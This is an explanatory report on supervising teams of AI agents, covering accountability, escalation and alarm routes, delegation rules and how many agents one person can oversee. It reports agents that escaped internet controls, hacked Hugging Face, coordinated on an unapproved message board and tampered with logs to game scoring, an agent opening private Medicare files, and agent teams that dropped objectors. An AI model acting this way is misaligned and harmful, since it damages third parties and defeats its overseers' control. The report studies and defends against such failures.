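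Withdrawing access has to include agents started by other agents. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can keep running unnoticed after someone shuts down the agent supervising them. They recommend building the orchestrator so that shutting it down also stops the agents below it, and setting time limits to stop any that keep running. If a register lists only the orchestrator, four coding agents could therefore still be working after the head of payments believes everything has stopped.

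A team of agents that pays suppliers' invoices would need the same decisions, probably sooner. The manager of accounts payable is its natural owner, but its work would also involve purchasing and the warehouse, and a payment to the wrong supplier is harder to reverse than a change to code.

### The dispute over new management

Specialists disagree about whether managing AI agents requires a new kind of management or only small additions to the ordinary kind. In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked an international panel of academics and practitioners whether they agreed that "Holding agentic AI accountable for its decisions and actions requires new management approaches." According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale*, 69 percent agreed or strongly agreed and 25 percent disagreed. The organisers chose the panel, so these percentages are weak evidence of what managers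 in general think.

Those who agreed argued that human management leaves much unsaid. Jai Ganesh, chief product officer at Harman International, wants companies to define which decisions an agent may make, what data it may use and when it must pass a decision upward. Managers set such limits for people too, but they can leave many of them to their own and their employees' judgment. The agents' confusion between euros and cents supports his point. Two experienced programmers would probably have known that payment systems often count in cents, or one would have asked the other, but the agents needed somebody to specify the unit in writing.

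Speed was another reason. David Hardoon, who leads AI enablement at Standard Chartered Bank, argued that management models built for human-paced work can't keep up with agents and need automated monitoring as well. Shelley McKinley, GitHub's chief legal officer, thought companies would have to redesign their processes so that people could trace an AI system's decisions and intervene in them.

The other side doubted that agents are so different. Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at IAG, pointed out that managers already delegate to people whose decisions they can't fully predict. Managers remain accountable by setting boundaries, checking results and monitoring where necessary. Dias would treat an agent as a new type of team member. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai argued that society already governs fast and opaque systems such as nuclear power, aviation and algorithmic trading. He wrote that governance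 starts with naming an accountable person rather than with a framework, and he suspects that calls for new models often help companies avoid naming one.

Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the statement, which refers to holding the AI itself accountable. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF rejected that idea, saying that software can't be accountable and that the people who make and deploy it are. Several panellists who wanted new management also noted that an AI system isn't a legal person. Both sides could accept that a person must be accountable for the agent.

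Whether ordinary management gives that person enough control is still disputed. Dias's comparison works well for delegation but less well for correction. An employee who has sent the wrong refunds will usually be embarrassed and take more care next time, and managers rely on this without thinking about it. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the usual ways of holding people to account assume that they care about their reputation and feel social pressure. Shah's examples also partly support his opponents, because airlines and nuclear plants have not only named people in charge but also specialised training, inspections and incident reporting that an ordinary office lacks.

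The measures that Reid and colleagues recommend support both sides of the argument. Named owners, limited permissions and the authority to stop work are familiar from managing people. But hiring staff has no close equivalent to testing a whole team of agents in a simulated workplace before it starts, which is recommended because agents that are safe individually may fail together. Shah seems right that a company should begin by naming an owner, which it can do this week under its existing management, but that owner will need some new tools to do the job properly.

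Existing management also doesn't settle how to pay the owner. Where salary depends on the number of people below, as in the case that The Irish Times discussed, a manager loses pay by giving work to agents and may still have to answer for what they do. If each agent counted as a subordinate, a manager could split one agent into three to justify a raise. Basing pay on the importance of the work and the harm it could do would avoid both problems, though these are harder to measure than headcount. Companies are also reconsidering the hierarchy itself. In Deloitte's survey, 53 percent had considered small pods or other non-hierarchical structures, since fewer jobs would involve supervising large teams, but only 16 percent had adopted them to a great extent.

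### When an agent directs people

Qadri and colleagues studied an agent that gave instructions to people as well as receiving them. The researchers work at Google, and some of their co-authors built the agent, which they call Team Agent. A large technology company deployed it to more than 20 teams, where it had its own account and worked in group chats, shared documents and bug trackers. It answered questions, and without being asked it also filed bugs, scheduled meetings, reminded people of tasks and privately commented on how they wrote to one another. Over five months it produced more than 11,000 responses. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

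Lines of authority over the agent were unclear. Each team had an administrator who decided which folders the agent could open, but anyone in the chat could tell it what to do. One participant compared it to an intern with nine people giving it orders. When the same participant asked the agent to respond less often, it agreed, but the participant did not know where in its memory the change was stored.

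The agent's authority over people was no clearer. It tagged one team's vice-president in 16 separate engineering bugs, as if executives normally helped to fix them. It also commented on many passages in another team's shared documents, marking them as wrong or out of date, and the developers found many notifications the next morning. Many of the supposed errors were only differences between older and newer versions. No manager had assigned this work, but people still had to spend time on it.

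Some participants disliked taking orders from software, and one used the word "babysat". Others wanted the agent to be more forceful. One argued that it should challenge people when they are talking nonsense, as a good technical program manager (the person who keeps a project on schedule) does. Another wanted it to chase colleagues about unfinished tasks. A third was pleased when it pointed out that their work had drifted from the team's plan.

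Personal feedback caused more resistance. One participant called it "a manager thing" that an agent should never do, although a manager among the participants could imagine the agent pointing out bad behaviour in the team chat when no human colleague dared to. The resistance is consistent with Workday's release, which reports that 75 percent of employees are ready to work with AI but not for it. Hanover Research collected those answers for Workday in May and June 2025. The interviews suggest that working "for" AI is too broad a category, since some people will happily take a reminder from an agent but not an assessment of their character.

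The agent could also make a reporting line appear to work when it didn't. One participant described asking for help in a team chat, where Team Agent reacted to the message. Colleagues assumed someone was handling the problem and stayed silent, but the agent wasn't helping. If the shop's clerk posted the 12-cent complaint in a chat with such an agent, the agent's quick reply could keep the head of payments from ever seeing it.

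Qadri and colleagues recommend giving agents an explicit place in the organisation's hierarchy, so that everyone knows who is responsible for an agent's actions. They also suggest starting with tight limits on what an agent may do unprompted and relaxing them as it proves reliable. The study didn't test either measure. It had only 17 participants, 11 of them software engineers, and four participants had used the agent for only a week. The developers who co-wrote the paper took no part in the interviews and saw only the findings and anonymised quotations, which limits their influence on the results. Since Team Agent mostly did coordination work found in any office, such as meetings, reminders and summaries, the participants' reactions may carry over to other fields better than findings about code review do.

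When an agent assigns work, there also needs to be a person who can hear objections. In one team, an engineering lead told Team Agent to stop talking in a shared channel, and it replied privately, asking the lead to give such feedback in private next time. The lead was impressed and shared a screenshot of the reply with the group, but someone with a serious objection would still need a person to take it to. IMDA recommends recording whether an agent is acting independently or on behalf of a particular person. Showing this to the people who receive the agent's requests would help a good deal. If the shop's orchestrator asked the accounts department to recalculate a month of refunds, the message could state that the request came on behalf of the head of payments, so an accountant who thought it was a mistake would know whom to ring.

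## How reports and alarms travel from agents to a person

The shop's clerk noticed the 12-cent refunds only three weeks after release. Agents often run into trouble much earlier, while they are still working, but a person hears about it only if a message gets through. That message travels much of the way from one agent to another.

Suppose the payments agent is now working on refunds to gift cards. In testing, it finds that the payment company is sometimes slow to reply, and that resending a refund occasionally makes the company pay twice. It reports both facts to the orchestrator and asks whether to keep resending. The orchestrator, which has a dozen other messages to handle, treats this one as a connection problem, tells the agent to wait longer before each new attempt, and closes the matter. That evening the engineer reads in a summary that gift-card refunds are on schedule and that the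 orchestrator has dealt with a connection delay. The summary doesn't mention double payments, so the engineer has no reason to ask about them.

### Raising the alarm

The documentation for Gas Town (2026), an orchestrator for coding agents by the programmer Steve Yegge, covers the whole route from worker to person. The person at the top, the "Overseer", tells an agent called the Mayor what to build. The Mayor splits the request into tasks, starts worker agents called polecats and summarises their progress. The Overseer therefore both assigns and supervises the work, and an outside commentary, *Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town*, calls this person the human operator.

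Gas Town shows how someone designed such a route, but it is weaker evidence of how well the route works. Yegge promised in *Gas Town Emergency User Manual* that it "works all night while you sleep". By May 2026 he had moved his own work to a successor, he writes in *Welcome to Gas City* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes Yegge admitting that he only ever used Gas Town to build itself, and that it broke down when a new version of Anthropic's Opus model kept fiddling with it instead of starting on other work.

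A worker that cannot continue runs a command that gives the problem's severity, a short description and, optionally, a longer explanation. Under Gas Town's rules, agents should escalate corrupted data, exposed passwords, unclear requirements and loops they cannot get out of, but not questions they can answer from context or temporary errors that a retry will fix. The payments agent could follow these rules and never report the double payments, because a slow reply looks like a temporary error.

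The agent also sets the severity to MEDIUM, HIGH or CRITICAL. In Gas Town's examples, "unclear requirements" are MEDIUM and an "ambiguous spec" is HIGH. The two are nearly the same, but only the HIGH one sends the Overseer an email.

Other agents watch the workers and can detect some problems without the workers' help. Gas Town's *Agent Management Commands* describes a Witness for each project, which checks on the workers there, and a Deacon, which checks on all the Witnesses. Another agent, Boot, checks whether the Deacon needs waking. These agents look for workers that have crashed, stalled or failed to exit properly, and a Witness does not interrupt a busy worker. The Overseer's screen for spotting problems sorts agents in much the same way, so an agent steadily building a refund system in the wrong currency unit would appear as "Working".

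When the work was finished, an agent called the Refinery would run the tests and, if they passed, merge the code without waiting for a person. The Overseer is therefore on the loop for merges, supervising them without approving each one, and relies heavily on alarms to learn of problems.

### The agent in the middle

In Gas Town, an escalation goes first to the Deacon, which can resolve it or forward it to the Mayor. The Mayor can resolve it or forward it to the Overseer. This spares the Overseer many small questions, but if the Deacon or the Mayor resolves something wrongly, the Overseer may never hear of it. The original report still exists, because Gas Town keeps a record of each escalation and what each agent did with it, but somebody has to open that record. In the shop, the payments agent's message about double payments could sit unread in such a record while the engineer read the positive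 summary.

The agent in the middle can also fall behind. Before January 2026, Gas Town's agents sent every problem to the Mayor. The first drawback listed in Gas Town's *Escalation System Design* (2026) is that the Mayor tended to build up a backlog, especially when many agents were working at once.

A supervising agent often knows the work only through other agents' accounts of it. Liu (2026), in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, tested how well an agent can manage under that restriction. The tasks were 200 real faults in Python software, and a repair counted if it passed the project's tests. The manager, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could not open the code. It read the description of the fault and sent workers running on a cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, to investigate two or three specific questions and reply with written summaries. After at most three rounds of questions, the manager wrote a plan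 and a worker carried it out. The manager then approved the repair or asked for changes, up to a limit of three attempts.

Liu compared this with three simpler arrangements:

| Arrangement | Faults repaired |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 directs GPT-5-mini and reviews its work | 62% |
| Sonnet 4.6 works alone | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini works alone first, then Sonnet 4.6 reviews | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini works alone | 51% |

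Reviewing on its own added only about five repairs in 200, which could easily be chance. Liu also changed the instructions for the review-only version partway through, so the 53 percent figure combines results from several versions. The manager helped much more when it decided what to investigate and planned the repair. A company that adds a reviewing agent at the end of its pipeline may therefore gain little from it.

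Liu also had GPT-5-mini manage other copies of itself. On a subset of 50 faults, this team repaired 42 percent, compared with 44 percent for GPT-5-mini alone. Liu concludes that a manager no more capable than its workers makes things worse, but the difference is only one fault. It is safer to conclude that the weak manager brought no visible benefit, although Liu estimates that the team processed about five times as much text.

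The summaries limited what even the strong manager could do. One repair needed an extra setting that no worker's report had mentioned, so the manager could not plan for it, and the team succeeded only when the worker added the setting unprompted. Letting the manager read the code itself made the results worse in a trial on five tasks, though that is too few to be conclusive. The manager tended to glance at a file and declare that somebody had already fixed the fault.

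In Liu's experiment, no agent raised an alarm and no person took part. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing what happens to an agent's warning. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. In ten of the tasks, the agents acted as a consultancy and wrote a business proposal, with each scenario based on conduct that a US regulator had alleged to be unlawful. In one, a regional bank wanted higher profits, which a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans.

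The other two tasks involved writing software. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which the false stories attracted more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. AI graders scored the consultancy proposals for ethics from 1 to 7, using the principles Anthropic publishes for its models, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. Part of the difference was due to single agents refusing the job more often, but it was still 2.27 points without the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system wrote them also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

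In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised concerns by email, but those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, ignored the emails, carried on, and dropped the objectors from later messages. The agent that compiled the final proposal therefore heard mainly from colleagues who had no objections. In the software team, one agent planned to recommend as much misinformation as possible and sent its plan to another for approval. The second agent had built a more balanced program, but approved the plan without comment. Shen and colleagues found these episodes by reading transcripts, so the episodes illustrate how a warning can disappear but don't show how often this happens.

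The result depends heavily on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost vanished in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but was as large as before in the news task. Shen and colleagues mostly found no gap with two GPT models, though both results have complications. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. The shape of the team made little difference across 90 variations. To find out whether its own agents will silence objectors, a company would have to test the team it actually uses.

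The agents in the consultancy could write only to other agents on their contact lists. An agent with a serious objection needs a contact outside its team that the other agents can't remove. Gas Town lets an agent escalate a problem directly to the Overseer. Its designers also plan an "emergency" category for security and data problems, which would always go to the Overseer, but the agent would still have to select the category itself.

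### When nobody answers

In Gas Town, an alarm's severity determines who is notified and how. A MEDIUM alarm creates a record and a message to the Mayor. A HIGH alarm also sends the Overseer an email, and a CRITICAL one adds a text message. If nobody acknowledges an alarm within four hours, the system raises its severity by one level and sends it again. It does this at most twice.

If the payments agent reported the double payments as MEDIUM at 11 p.m., the first email would go out at 3 a.m. at the earliest, and the engineer would probably read it at breakfast. Nothing in the escalation process pauses the other agents, so they could spend the night building on code that sometimes pays customers twice.

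The contact details are blank by default, so on a fresh installation a CRITICAL alarm has no human address to go to until someone enters an email address. The January design allowed the email and text functions to start as placeholders that only wrote a warning to a log. The current version has settings for a mail server and a text-message service, but the user has to fill those in too.

Acknowledging an alarm also stops the reminders for good. This is reasonable if the person who acknowledges it then fixes the problem, but if they are interrupted and forget, the alarm stays open and nothing sends it again. The design includes a record of who closes an alarm but not of who acknowledges it, which would make it hard to find the person who had promised to look into it.

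A company could instead have agents wait by default until a person answers. The payments agent would then stop, and so would the agents that depend on its code. This is safer but slower, and it would be excessive for a question about the colour of a button. The choice of default should depend on what the agents could damage if they continued without an answer.

### Passing authority down the chain

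Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), all at Google DeepMind, propose rules for making that choice in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. Their framework covers any chain in which people and agents hand tasks to one another. They argue that when someone delegates a task, authority and responsibility have to move with it.

Each time an agent delegates part of its task, it should pass on only the permissions that part requires. If the shop's payments agent starts a helper to write a test, the helper needs the dummy payment account but not the customer database, even if the payments agent can open both. This limits the damage a helper can do if it goes wrong.

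An agent remains responsible for the whole task it accepted, including the parts it delegated. It must check the work of the agent directly below it and send a signed statement of the result up the chain. The person at the top then only needs to know that the agent immediately below checks its own subordinates properly, and doesn't have to inspect every agent in the chain.

A signature proves who made a statement, which helps an investigator later, but the statement may still be wrong. In the 12-cent case, the testing agent could have signed an honest report that all the tests had passed. Tomašev and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring a delegator to divide work until somebody can verify the result of each piece. That would work for each piece of the refund code, but the mistake was in how the pieces fitted together.

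Tomašev and colleagues also want long chains to have fixed points, called liability firebreaks, that an agent cannot go past on its existing authority. The agent must either take on full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority. The first option makes sense in the markets they have in mind, where agents put up money as a guarantee. The shop's agents have no money to lose, so only the second is much use to the shop. It could place a firebreak before the first live refund. The engineer's original request would then cover all the building and testing, but a person would have to authorise the agents again before they paid anyone.

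The framework also bases the response to a failure on whether the task is reversible. If an agent fails at a reversible task, the system can give the task to another agent without involving a person. If the task is important and irreversible, the system must either end the work at once or refer the failure to a person. This has an advantage over Gas Town's severity levels, which require an agent to judge severity in the middle of a problem it may not understand. The shop can instead list in advance which actions it cannot undo. Sending money would be on the list, so a slow reply from the payment company would halt the refunds even if the agent thought the delay was trivial.

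Agents must also question the instructions they receive. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. If every agent in a long chain has a wide zone, a small misunderstanding at the top can pass all the way down. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge an ambiguous request or ask a person to confirm it, but they recognise that a person who receives too many such requests will start approving them without looking. Whether this happens depends on how much one supervisor can attend to.

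Tomašev and colleagues proposed the framework but did not test it on working agents. Narrower permissions and a list of irreversible actions are ordinary precautions that a company could adopt now. The signed statements and financial guarantees would need technical systems that most offices don't have.

### From event to awareness, and from awareness to stop

Two intervals measure how well an alarm route works. The time to awareness runs from the first harmful or forbidden action to the moment a person who can respond knows about it. The time to stop runs from that moment until the agents can no longer continue. If harm builds up at a steady rate, the total harm is that rate multiplied by the sum of the two intervals.

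For example, if the shop made 40 partial refunds a day and each fell €11.88 short, customers would lose about €475 a day, or nearly €10,000 over the three weeks before the clerk noticed. If an engineer stopped the refunds within a minute of hearing about the problem instead of an hour, that would save almost nothing. A daily check of refunds requested against refunds paid would save more than €9,000.

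The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows the same imbalance on a larger scale. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, mainly a research model used only internally. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models, running with reduced safeguards, got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into other companies' systems. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

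The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. On 20 July, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

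OpenAI learned of the attack nine days after it began. It started responding the same day, but the attack had been over for a week. The victim had noticed the intrusion and cut off the credentials before OpenAI, which was running the agents, knew that it was responsible.

The result changes if response time is measured from an earlier event. According to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI says the behaviour behind the breach first emerged more than two months before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Missing a sign lengthens the time to awareness, while failing to act on a sign that someone noticed lengthens the time to stop, so OpenAI's time to stop may have been weeks. Companies that publish response times should say which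 event they measure from.

Outsiders have had little chance to examine those earlier weeks. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The account of who saw the warnings and why they didn't lead to a halt therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

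OpenAI concludes that the automated safeguards on its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe, which implies that those safeguards were not protecting these tests. It plans to improve its monitoring and alerts, monitor the agents' written reasoning and centralise its handling of incidents. The first two changes should help people learn of unsafe behaviour sooner. The third could help with warnings that people see but don't act on, if it gives people one place to send those warnings.

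A reporting route like Gas Town's would have been little help at OpenAI, because it relies on agents to report their own difficulties and to notice when other agents are stuck. These agents were busy and making progress. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they also tried to tamper with logs to get their cheating past the test's scoring system. An alarm for that kind of behaviour has to come from something the agents can't edit, such as a record of network traffic kept on a separate system.

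In another case, it took much longer for the company to find out. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, between 44 and 74 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September. It isn't clear from these dates who noticed the access or what ended the agent's run. The agent opened the files more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, so an alarm in June would have given OpenAI a reason to look harder at what its agents could reach before that attack.

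The time taken to stop an agent matters less here, because stopping it does not undo the fact that it has read a private file. The people affected need to know what it opened so that they can protect themselves, so the delay between the developer finding out and the victim finding out also matters. In the Medicare case, that delay was between 10 and 40 days. OpenAI published its first statement on the 2026 Hugging Face attack on 21 July, one day after it linked the attack to its agents. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in by then.

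### What a working stop requires

An alarm is useful only if somebody is there to receive it. The shop's register lists the head of payments and a deputy, but neither is likely to be awake at three in the morning. If the agents work through the night, the shop needs a rota with one named person on duty at any time. The rota should also specify how quickly that person must answer and who to contact next if they don't. A small company that can't afford this could let the agents write and test code overnight but withhold permission to merge code or spend money until somebody is at work.

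The person on duty must also be allowed to stop the agents before being sure that something is wrong. Waiting for proof, or for permission from a manager who wants the feature finished, adds to the time it takes to stop them. Tomašev and colleagues describe a related problem in aviation, where junior crew members may keep quiet about a danger because the captain far outranks them. For the same reason, a junior engineer on the night shift could hesitate to halt a project that matters to the head of payments.

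The shop should therefore state in writing that nobody will be penalized for a halt made in good faith, even if it proves unnecessary. An unnecessary halt loses a few hours of the agents' work. If halts become so frequent that the agents get little done, the alarms need adjusting, but the person who responded to them still did the job correctly. Neither OpenAI case shows whether fear of a penalty played any part. But when nobody acts on a warning, a company should ask whether the people who saw it believed they were allowed to act.

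Finally, the stop has to reach every agent. Gas Town's *Services Commands* describes the command "gt down" as stopping all Gas Town services. By default it stops the Mayor, the Deacon, the Witnesses and the Refinery, but leaves the workers running. The workers can't merge anything without the Refinery, but they can still use any other access they have, and the agents that were watching them are no longer running. Stopping the workers as well takes an additional option or a different command, and someone who learned this during an emergency would lose valuable minutes.

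Withdrawing access is more reliable than switching off agents one by one. If the shop cancels the agents' key to the payment account, no agent can use it to send a refund, including any helper that nobody knew about. The agents need their own key for this to work, because cancelling one shared with the shop's ordinary checkout also stops legitimate sales, which will make the person on duty hesitate. The payment company can also block the key, much as Hugging Face did, so its emergency number should be on the rota.

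The same holds outside software. An agent that pays suppliers needs a bank account with a limit that the bank enforces and a person who can freeze the account. The company can test how quickly it can stop its agents before it has to do so in earnest. It can start a harmless run one evening, have somebody raise a false alarm without warning the person on duty, and record how long it takes for the last agent to lose access.

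## How many agents one person can supervise

The refund pipeline is behind schedule, and the head of payments wants the engineer to run eight coding agents instead of four. Whether that is wise depends on the engineer's span of control, the number of subordinates one supervisor can direct and check adequately. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the important question for agents is how many a person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They expect the answer to depend on the work, with closer oversight for sensitive tasks than for routine ones, but they don't give a number. Researchers have been trying to calculate one for robots for more than twenty years.

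### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. They calculate it from two durations. The unattended time, which they call neglect time, is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns to something else. The interaction time is how long the person then needs to set it going again. The formula is:

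number of agents = unattended time / interaction time + 1

While one agent works alone, the operator can attend to others until the first needs attention again. Dividing the time an agent works alone by the time it needs from the operator gives the number of other agents the operator can handle, and adding 1 counts the first agent. If the shop's agents each run for 24 minutes and then need six minutes of the engineer's attention, the limit is 24 / 6 + 1, or five agents.

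Those six minutes include more than typing an answer. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning its actions, and turning the plan into instructions. They suspect that understanding the situation limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. If the engineer needs another two minutes to remember what the payments agent was doing and why, each stop takes eight minutes and the limit falls to 24 / 8 + 1, or four agents.

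Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, objected that the original formula describes a perfect system, in which nobody causes delays. They studied people who supervise several drones, and added waiting time to the denominator:

number of agents = unattended time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell include the time spent getting one's bearings in interaction time, so the engineer's two extra minutes belong in that category, but they lower the result in the same way.

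In one simulation, a single person supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Accounting for the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67 percent, mostly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed them. Even when the drones acted on their own unless the operator objected, the prediction fell by 36 percent.

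Cummings and Mitchell intend the result as an upper limit, not a forecast. Their version of the formula may be too strict for office work because it counts two minutes that an agent waits unnoticed as two minutes of the engineer's time. This caution makes sense for a drone that may be flying off course, but a coding agent that has stopped to ask a question usually loses only time.

### A fully occupied operator

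Each agent works unattended for 24 minutes and then needs eight minutes of the engineer's attention, so four agents take up the whole 32-minute cycle. The engineer finishes with the fourth agent just as the first one stops again, which leaves no time to read the code the agents have written.

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. With eight-minute stops, three agents would occupy the engineer for 75 percent of each cycle and two agents for 50 percent. By that standard, the shop should run no more than two agents, or perhaps three if the engineer has no other duties.

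The calculation also assumes that the agents' requests arrive at even intervals. If one problem takes the engineer 20 minutes instead of eight, each of the other three agents stands idle for 12 minutes. Ordinary variation causes smaller delays all day. If the lengths of the runs and stops have the same averages but follow the exponential distribution used in textbook queueing models, each agent waits about eight minutes per cycle. The engineer still has nothing to do for about a fifth of the time, but in short, unpredictable gaps that are little use for careful reading.

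Some agents may also have harder tasks than others, so it helps to calculate the share of the engineer's time that each one needs. This is its interaction time divided by the length of its whole cycle. In the even case, each agent takes 25 percent. But the page agent might run for 27 minutes and then need three minutes of the engineer's time, or 10 percent, while the payments agent runs for 12 minutes and then needs 12 minutes, or 50 percent. The shares must add up to less than 100 percent, so the engineer could manage several page agents, but two payments agents would take all of the engineer's time.

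Finally, the formula treats the length of a stop as fixed, but Olsen and Goodrich expect it to grow with the number of robots. A person with more robots spends longer deciding which to help and remembering what each was doing. Software can choose the next robot, but it may choose badly. If it always picks the robot making the least progress, it will keep sending the operator back to one with a broken wheel. The operator may also take longer to understand a robot's problem if they don't know why the software picked that robot. An orchestrator that decides which agent's question the engineer sees first could cause the same problems.

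### Testing the formula with robots

Olsen tested the idea with a colleague, Wood, in a computer game. As Olsen and Wood report in *Fan-out*, eight people raced to find ten targets in a maze, each with 18 simulated robots. The controls stayed the same while the robots became more capable. The average number of robots that a person kept moving was:

| Type of robot | Maze with many obstacles | Maze with fewer obstacles |
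|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

More capable robots ran for longer without help, and the number one person could supervise rose roughly as the formula predicts. The same robots got further alone in the easier maze. This suggests that how many agents one of the shop's engineers can supervise on tidy, well-tested code is a poor guide to how many they can supervise on an old payment system full of exceptions.

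Olsen and Wood then changed only the robots' speed. Faster robots reached obstacles sooner and so needed help sooner. With the bouncing robots, a fivefold increase in speed cut the number kept moving from 4.4 to 1.6. Multiplying speed by the number in motion suggests that the fast robots still covered about 80 percent more ground. A company that switches to a faster model may therefore need to give each engineer fewer agents, even if they get more work done. The number of agents running is also a poor target on its own, because slowing the robots down is enough to raise it.

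The players tried hard because there were prizes. In earlier trials with a flat payment, some participants made little effort, and fan-out was lower. Those trials also lasted no more than two hours per person. An engineer who supervises agents all day, without competing for a prize, may manage fewer agents than the players did in a short contest.

Olsen and Wood made the first attempt to measure unattended time by leaving robots alone and timing how long they kept going. The resulting times were much longer than those in actual use, because players often stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot to get around an obstacle. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, therefore separate how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. They found that the two most common versions of the formula overestimate fan-out,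 and that separating the two times makes the predictions more accurate. Likewise, an engineer who checks on an AI agent every ten minutes gains little from its ability to run safely for an hour.

### Agents kept busy and agents checked

Olsen and Wood counted a robot as active if it was moving. This was reasonable in their game, where a moving robot was always getting closer to its goal and none crashed. A coding agent can stay busy while it does the wrong thing, as the payments agent did when it treated euros as cents. Fan-out therefore measures how many agents a person can keep supplied with instructions, which may be far more than the person can check.

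Suppose the engineer needs ten minutes per run to read what an agent has produced, on top of the eight minutes of attention. The limit is now 24 / 18 + 1, or 2.3, so the engineer can handle two agents. Those two would take up 86 percent of the engineer's time. To stay under 70 percent, the engineer could run only one. The figures are invented, but they show how much the limit depends on whether supervision includes reading the agents' work.

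Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, reviewed experiments in which one person controlled several vehicles. Estimates of how many vehicles one person could control ranged from two drones, when the person had to manage both the route and the onboard equipment, to 12 missiles that flew themselves and needed only high-level decisions. Cummings and colleagues doubt that these figures are comparable, because the experiments differed in how much the automation did and in what counted as control.

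In one of the experiments, operators could accept each attack plan that combat drones proposed, reject it, or suggest another. The plans were usually right, and operators came to accept them automatically. Under the higher levels of automation, the drones then struck more things that weren't targets. The operators were in the loop for every plan but had largely stopped checking, which a count of the drones under their control wouldn't have shown.

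Being on the loop carries a similar risk. During the war in Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system fired automatically unless its operators vetoed the decision within about 15 seconds. It shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The operators nominally supervised each decision, but they had little chance of judging it correctly because their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training on a very complex system.

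Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether automation should wait for the operator's approval or go ahead unless the operator objects. In one set, people who controlled up to four drones performed best and understood the situation best when the automation had to wait for their approval. In other work, operators who scheduled high-level tasks did better when the automation went ahead unless they objected. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues explain that asking for approval every time can overwhelm operators, while asking only for objections encourages them to trust the machine too much. The shop can reduce these problems by asking for approval only where a mistake would be serious, such as a change to the payment code.

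Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, similarly treats overseeing many agents as a problem of dividing scarce attention. A supervisor may be able to follow one agent in detail but not hundreds, and so has to decide which agents and which kinds of behaviour deserve scrutiny. The engineer could read every line from the payments agent and only glance at the page agent's work. The engineer could then supervise more agents, provided the shop doesn't count work that was only glanced at as checked.

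### When an agent should ask

The fan-out formula takes the agents' need for help as given. Wang and colleagues ask how a system could manage that need when several agents share one person. Their model divides time into short periods. In each period, the person is available with a certain probability and can answer at most one question.

Each agent lacks one piece of information and may also have work that doesn't depend on it. In any period, the agent can do that work or search old records for the answer. It can also submit a question to the person and keep working or searching while it waits. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question. A central controller makes these choices and selects which agent's question the person answers next, so as to minimize the total penalty for delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

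Searching becomes less promising with each failure. Let p be the probability that the records contain the answer, and s the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is:

p × s × (1 − s)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − s)^k)

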